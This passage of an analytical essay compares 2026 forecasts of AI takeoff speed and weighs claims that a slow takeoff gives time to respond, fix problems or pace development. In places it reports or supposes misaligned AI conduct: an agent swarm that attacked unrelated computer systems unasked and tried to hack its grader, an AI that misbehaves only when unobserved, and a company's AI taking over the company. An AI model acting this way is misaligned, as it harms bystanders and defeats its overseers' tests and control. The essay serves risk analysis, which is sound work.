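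The leading defender of slow takeoff can give a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by late 2027 without contradicting what he said in 2018. His argument then was about what happens before the most powerful AI arrives, not about the date, and he already gave a fast takeoff a substantial chance. But his premise that weaker systems will transform the world first would look much less plausible if superintelligence arrived while the economy was still growing at its usual pace.

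### Later dates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects all this to take longer. In the discussion that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil disagreed with Christiano and Kokotajlo mainly about whether better AI software can keep producing better AI software for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips. He described this as something like ten years of progress in six months and gave it a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years. Patel's introduction uses the higher figure and gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed.

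Ron Bodkin's forecast is later than the AI Futures Project's for a different reason. *AI Takeoff*, which Bodkin posted in November, starts from the group's model but splits research taste into two skills. One is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at larger scale, which AI can practise because later experiments show whether it was right. The other is judging whether a measured improvement reflects anything valuable, which is much harder to check. In this version of the model, each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves the first skill by three standard deviations and the second by half of one.

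If one skill improves at a sixth of the speed, top-expert-dominating AI arrives only twenty months later, in February 2029 instead of June 2027, because the other gains continue to compound. This result is useful to anyone who thinks fuzzy judgment will hold AI back, although the figure of half a standard deviation is assumed rather than measured. Tadepalli objects more broadly that METR's evidence is about AI automating AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field. The assessment does not cover that step.

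The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts also allowed for much later dates. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast an easier milestone, the automated coder, which a leading company would value more for coding than all its human software engineers. Each forecaster gave a date by which they were 90% sure it would arrive. Kokotajlo's was April 2030, Halstead's January 2050 and Lifland's October 2070, some forty years after Lifland's median of January 2030. These dates predate METR's assessment, and the group's medians have since moved much closer. But they show how much room for delay even people with fairly short timelines were leaving only three months before.

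| Forecaster | What arrives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three by November 2027, if developers do not slow down |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
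| Bodkin | Top-expert-dominating AI | February 2029, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Most of the rows describe different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. Erdil's 20%, for example, covers a period one year longer than the AI Futures Project's 35–65%, so the gap between the two forecasts is wider than it looks.

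### Classifying the 2027 forecast

In one version of the forecast, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in mid-2027 and top-expert-dominating AI arrives at the end of that year. The labels below are inferred from the definitions, and none of the forecasters has endorsed them.

| Test | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's durations | Moderate | It takes months, or about two years if it began in October 2025 |
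| Cotton-Barratt and Ord's durations | Fast or slow | Months count as fast and years as slow |
| Christiano's economic test | Fast, if output then doubles within a year | No four-year doubling will have come first |
| AI Impacts' jump test | Gradual | No single step need be ten years ahead of trend |
| Onset | Early | It comes about two decades before the 2047 median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers |

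The economic label is the easiest to check. Four years at the 3.1% growth that the International Monetary Fund expects for 2026 would add about 13% to world output, and four years at the record pace would add only 26%. Output cannot realistically complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2027, so if it doubled within 2028 alone, the takeoff would be fast.

The forecast does not guarantee that output would double, though. If growth stays at 3.1% until the end of 2027, the four-year doubling could still come first if output then grew by about 82% in 2028, or by an average of 37% a year for two years or 25% for three, before the first one-year doubling began. An economy that grew by 10% in 2028, 25% in 2029 and 50% in 2030, and then doubled in 2031, would have had a slow takeoff, even though superintelligence had arrived on the same day. If approvals, construction and habit prevented output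 from ever doubling within a year, the takeoff would be neither slow nor fast. So far the economic signs are mixed even inside the industry, and part of Patel's interview with Christiano is about why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled.

The doubled pace that METR reported put Anthropic about one year ahead of its old trend after twelve months, while the jump test requires ten years for a moderate discontinuity. Erdil describes an intelligence explosion as ten years of progress in six months, which is 9.5 years ahead of trend. That would fall just short of the threshold if a single model delivered the whole gain, and far short if the gain were spread over several models. A much larger explosion could pass the threshold, but only if one model delivered most of the gain.

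Progress may look less gradual to outsiders. Mythos, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, was well ahead of its predecessors. Anthropic's internal models show progress continuing at a faster rate, which rules out a single step up at Mythos with no other change in pace. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looks only at public models could still argue for that.

Whether takeoff has begun depends on what marks its start. If it starts with the first superhuman AI researcher, it has not begun. If it starts when AI first makes AI research clearly faster, as in the four dated paths described earlier, METR's assessment suggests it probably has. Anthropic's safety policy includes a similar threshold, called dramatically accelerated progress, which requires that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. In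 its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Moving the forecast to Bodkin's date of February 2029 changes almost none of these labels. That date would still be early by the standards of the 2023 survey, and output would still not have time for a four-year doubling unless growth rose sharply in 2027. Erdil's median of 2040 leaves time for a four-year doubling, so takeoff under his forecast could be slow or fast.

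The jump test does not separate the AI Futures Project from its sceptics either. Narayanan predicts that even complete automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs will bring no discontinuity, because people will keep the essential but hard-to-specify work between the tasks. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies without making the engineers obsolete. The AI Futures Project also expects progress without a large jump, but it expects AI to take over the remaining work too, perhaps by the end of 2027.

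## What does not follow from calling a takeoff slow or fast

We can infer little about two forecasters' other beliefs from a shared label, as Narayanan and the AI Futures Project show. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen, who works at the AI Futures Project, gives this as a reason to drop the words "slow" and "fast". He thinks they make it easy to bring in other claims without arguing for them, such as that a slow takeoff means people will have recognized the danger, or that alignment will be much easier. One reader replied that the names are bad, but that whether progress will be continuous or discontinuous has been a central disagreement in AI safety for about ten years. The reader is right that it is worth arguing about whether progress will jump, but the claims Larsen describes still need further premises.

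### "Slow means there will be time to respond"

Sam Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected worry about AI to spread until it matched or exceeded worry about climate change, and thought the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. They were writing about takeoffs that last years or decades, and it is reasonable to expect this kind of response in that time. The same expectation doesn't carry over to a takeoff that people call slow only because it has no jumps.

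Suppose a safety review takes 12 months and AI capability doubles every 12 months. When the reviewers finish, the newest AI is one doubling ahead of the system they examined. If capability doubles every two months, the newest AI is six doublings ahead, or 64 times as capable on whatever scale is doubling. This can happen even if no single system is far ahead of the one before it. To stay only one doubling behind, the reviewers would have to finish in two months.

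The lag can also grow during a single takeoff. On the accelerating path described earlier, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. A 12-month review that begins at the start of that path ends one doubling behind, while one that begins after the fifth doubling ends more than four behind. The first five doublings take 40 months and the next five take only 13, so most of those 53 months come early, when AI is least dangerous.

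Altman expected something like this, writing in the same post that even a transition that starts slowly would probably happen "pretty quickly in the final stages". But according to *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, many people who talk about slow takeoff seem to picture mostly the early part, which humans can still understand. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which would leave time for one such review.

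Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use the term "control lag" for when important changes to deployed systems come faster than people can assess them and respond. They point out that smooth progress can strain safeguards just as a sudden leap can, but that a lag doesn't prove the safeguards will fail. Existing restrictions may already cover the new system, or a company may hold it back until the review is finished. A company that always waited would never deploy an unreviewed system, but if capability doubled every two months, it would release one model in the time its competitors released six and would be under heavy pressure to stop waiting.

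A long takeoff means more calendar time will pass. Whether a government can pass a law in that time depends on how long the law takes and how much AI changes in the meantime. We can't infer either from calling a takeoff slow or fast.

### "Gradual means problems show up early and get fixed"

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2022) argues that a slow takeoff would give more warning than a fast one. In a fast takeoff, he says, the risk of AI taking over never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who were already worried will do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI is already a very big deal before AGI arrives. Many alignment problems will have appeared in systems that can't cause a catastrophe, and industry will be doing a lot of work on them.

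The speed of takeoff affects what people worried about AI should do. If takeoff is fast, they are an ordinary research field with a technical problem to solve. If it is slow, they are in "a weird collaboration across time" with a much larger number of later researchers, who will be responsible for aligning the powerful systems. In that case, the most useful work is whatever those researchers would neglect, so choosing a project means predicting what will be obvious to whom, and when.

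Shlegeris gave the examples of having AI systems argue against each other and using current systems to help people evaluate the next ones. He had come to think that developers would obviously use simple versions of both. The researchers who proposed these methods had mostly worked out how far the methods could go, but he did not know whether developers would take them that far.

Shlegeris expected problems to appear early and attract work, but it does not follow that people will fix them. He feared that the later researchers "won't be cautious enough in some ways". For a fix to last, the problem has to appear in a weaker system, somebody has to recognise it, the company has to give up time or money to remove the cause, and the repair has to keep working in more capable systems.

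Using weaker AI widely does help with the first of these. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every million tasks. Testers who give it 10,000 tasks have about a 1% chance of seeing the harmful behavior, but once customers give it ten million tasks a day, it happens about ten times a day. This is a good argument for Altman's policy of releasing less powerful systems and learning from them. But the argument fails for an AI that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it, the possibility Yudkowsky raised, because such an AI would cause no early incidents however many tasks people gave it.

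The rest depends on institutions, and an incident in 2026 tested them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes the incident, which involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

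This is the kind of early warning we should expect if Shlegeris's argument is right. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants every leading AI company to act as if the incident had been its own. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. But he also thinks people could easily dismiss the incident because it did so little damage or because it looks like one company's failure. So even though the warning came early, people may still not act on it.

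Formal rules don't remove this difficulty. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a rule requiring a company to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on judgment, under great pressure to let progress continue, and companies would probably carry on "but now with a stamp of approval". Most of these auditors don't exist yet, and good ones might prove this prediction wrong, but the hopeful view of gradual takeoff depends on their doing so.

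A takeoff could be slow for a reason that makes problems harder to find. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss AI modelled on the brain, which would be harder to understand and control than AI with a clear internal structure. For the same reason, it might be less able to improve itself quickly. They suggest that we should perhaps prefer it, because a slow takeoff looks so much better. That choice would allow more time to look for problems but make them harder to fix.

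Early warning does have implications for research priorities. Shlegeris concludes that people who expect a slow takeoff should look for the problems industry will miss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that technical researchers should concentrate on fast takeoffs, because less other work will get done in them. For example, if 10,000 researcher-years of safety work get done in a slow takeoff and 100 in a fast one, ten more researcher-years add 0.1% in the first case and 10% in the second. Neither recommendation depends on the work succeeding.

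### "Only a fast takeoff lets one project pull far ahead"

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff was more likely to leave many projects with comparable AI, since developers would license copies and competitors would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo often heard a stronger version of this argument. People told him that jumps in technology are rare and that no project can produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, so rivals only slightly behind the leader will always be able to unite against it.

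Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gives at least a 30% chance that one project will get far enough ahead to take over the world if it chooses to. He argues that a thirty-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships appeared. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of about four months to three years should have the same effect.

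In Kokotajlo's model, a project can get such a lead even if its rivals together discover far more. Each project can use its own secret discoveries plus everything anyone has published, so the one with the most secrets is ahead of every rival. Kokotajlo thought a company might keep its secrets for long enough, because leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thought an entire economy leaked much more than one AI project would.

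If a lead stays the same in calendar time and progress becomes ten times as fast, a six-month lead is worth five years of progress at the old pace, as in Cotra's scenarios. In his post, Kokotajlo equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of progress at the old pace when progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, but the correct range is 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead is therefore worth the thirty years he considered decisive only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

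Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone starts innovating ten times as fast, a rival needs only a tenth of the time to find the ideas the leader is hiding. The next table compares a constant six-month lead with a fixed stock of secret ideas.

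| Pace of progress | What a lead of six months is worth | How long a rival needs to match half a year's worth of old-pace ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Half a year of progress | Six months |
| 10 times | 5 years of progress | 18 days |
| 100 times | 50 years of progress | 2 days |

Which column applies depends on where the leader's progress comes from. Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If each car relies on its own engine, the distance between them grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, as public research helps both AI projects, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap becomes much shorter.

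Kokotajlo wrote that this overturned his core argument and led to something close to the opposite conclusion, at least if many projects share the progress. He still thought that a lead of three years or less could be decisive, and that one corporation might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that he was imagining a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying and activism backed by better technology, not fighting it, and that this would probably happen after the company's own AI had taken over the company.

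A fast takeoff doesn't imply that one project will pull ahead, either. If a researcher publishes the missing idea and ten laboratories can use it the next day, AI may advance suddenly without any of them gaining a lead. To forecast whether one project will pull ahead, we need to know how much of its progress stays secret and for how long. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report suggest that at least one leading company has discoveries it thinks would help its rivals, but they don't show how large a lead those discoveries give it.

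### "Start early to keep the takeoff slow"

Altman's 2023 post also described four possibilities, depending on whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is then slow or fast. In the passage reproduced in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He argued that short timelines seemed to make coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely, because less unused computing power would have built up.

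Suppose the world has a million suitable chips today and the number doubles every year. If someone invents the decisive software now, developers must wait three years to run it on eight million chips, but if someone invents it three years from now, they can do so the same day.

Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz set out the best published defence in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither was fully convinced by it. They concede that a late start followed by a slow takeoff would be better still, but argue that a late start makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 there were only a handful of leading laboratories, all Western and most openly worried about AI risk. Training also needed so much computing power that everyone could see who was doing it, and none of these conditions was sure to last.

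They then argue that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems instead of imagining them, governments tend to regulate things that already exist, and ordinary people learn to live with AI by using it. Finally, they argue that people can get through such a takeoff safely by using each generation of AI to help align the next and by slowing down together if tests reveal a danger.

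Suppose that with an early start, takeoff begins in three years and lasts three years, while with a late start, it begins in eight years and lasts one. The early start gives up three years in total but gains two years of takeoff. If a year of takeoff is worth *v* ordinary years, the early start is worth 3 + 3*v* and the late one 8 + *v*, so starting early is better if *v* is more than 2.5. One commenter put *v* at about ten for alignment research, which makes the early start worth 33 ordinary years and the late one 18. But if takeoff lasts one year in both cases, the early start is worth only 3 + *v*, which is five years less than the late one whatever *v* is.

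The question is therefore whether starting early makes takeoff longer. A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post objected that "You can't just choose" a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can choose to hurry, but they can only hope that this slows takeoff. In a LessWrong discussion of Altman's chip plans, someone pointed out that a later start means a faster takeoff if the end date is fixed, but that some ways of speeding up AI bring the end forward by more than the start.

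In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* (2024) objects that this would enlarge the stockpile he had said he wanted to avoid. Even 1% of the sum would have nearly doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Altman's inconsistency doesn't make his earlier argument wrong, but it does show that an early start leads to a slow takeoff only if the supply of chips stays tight afterwards.

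The argument also assumes that chips will keep piling up while AI developers wait. That is plausible if other industries buy them, but much less so if AI companies are paying for the new factories. wolajacy (2026), arguing against a pause in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects one to frighten investors and bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. If so, companies would also order far fewer chips, and the stockpile that made waiting look dangerous would grow more slowly.

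This supports a narrower conclusion than Altman's. Banning large training runs without limiting chip production would probably make the eventual takeoff faster, so someone who accepts the argument should want any slowdown to cover chips as well as software, but need not want AGI as soon as possible.

### Expecting a slow takeoff and deciding to slow down

By the second half of 2026, much of the debate was about how people should influence the speed of AI development. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as moderating when AI above a given capability level is developed in some jurisdiction. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing from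 a pause, because pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it, but adds that nobody knows how it would work in practice. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) calls the ability to pace AI development "capability restraint".

Predicting a slow takeoff is different from pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI development. People who confuse the two may conclude from a slow forecast that nobody needs to slow development, or from a fast one that nobody can. Both mistakes come from treating the speed as fixed, but the AI Futures Project's dates, for example, apply only if no one deliberately slows development.

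AI progress can slow down and still be fast, as Amodei's position illustrates. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that companies must slow down. He added that "progress will still seem fast." If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, halving it would only return the company to its 2024 and 2025 pace.

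Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he believes, even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Hadshar and Lintz's claim that time during takeoff is the most valuable, but Amodei uses it to argue for slowing down, because he thinks that time has arrived. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

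In November, Amodei followed with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considers stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. One principle is a speed limit. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily.

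The AI Futures Project replied on 1 December. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so this probably requires an international agreement. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an agreement. It would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

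The group also estimated how much time some of the proposals would gain. Its figures for the waiting periods and the delayed training run are medians from its model, and it considers the figures for the longer waiting period highly uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One large training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for top-expert-dominating AI |
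| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for the researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for top-expert-dominating AI |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

The six-week delay gains so little because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland suspects the model slightly underestimates it. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would move chips from improving AI to safety research and serving customers. They think even a year is probably not enough, and would use that time to negotiate something more durable.

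These measures would not turn a fast takeoff into a slow one. In the version of the 2027 forecast discussed earlier, a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the middle of the year and top-expert-dominating AI at the end. A 60- to 90-day wait would move the first to about September 2027 and the second to April or May 2028. The gap between them would grow from six months to between seven and a half and nine months. Bostrom would still call that moderate, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord would still call it fast. The extra months could still be valuable, particularly if a safety review takes three of them.

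Pacing also raises the question of who should set the speed, which no takeoff forecast can answer. Karpf agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's legal proposals but thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is still woefully inadequate. Westover worries that a company that plans to stop only when a model looks dangerous may stop too late, like a driver who plans to brake near the edge of a cliff and finds that the brakes work less well than expected.

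Lawfare describes *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, as a policy roadmap for delaying superintelligence, in which the United States and China agree to be extremely open with each other about AI research. Someone who saw only the title might mistake the plan for a forecast and count Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, among those who expect a slow takeoff. He and his colleagues published it in the same year as their forecast for 2027.
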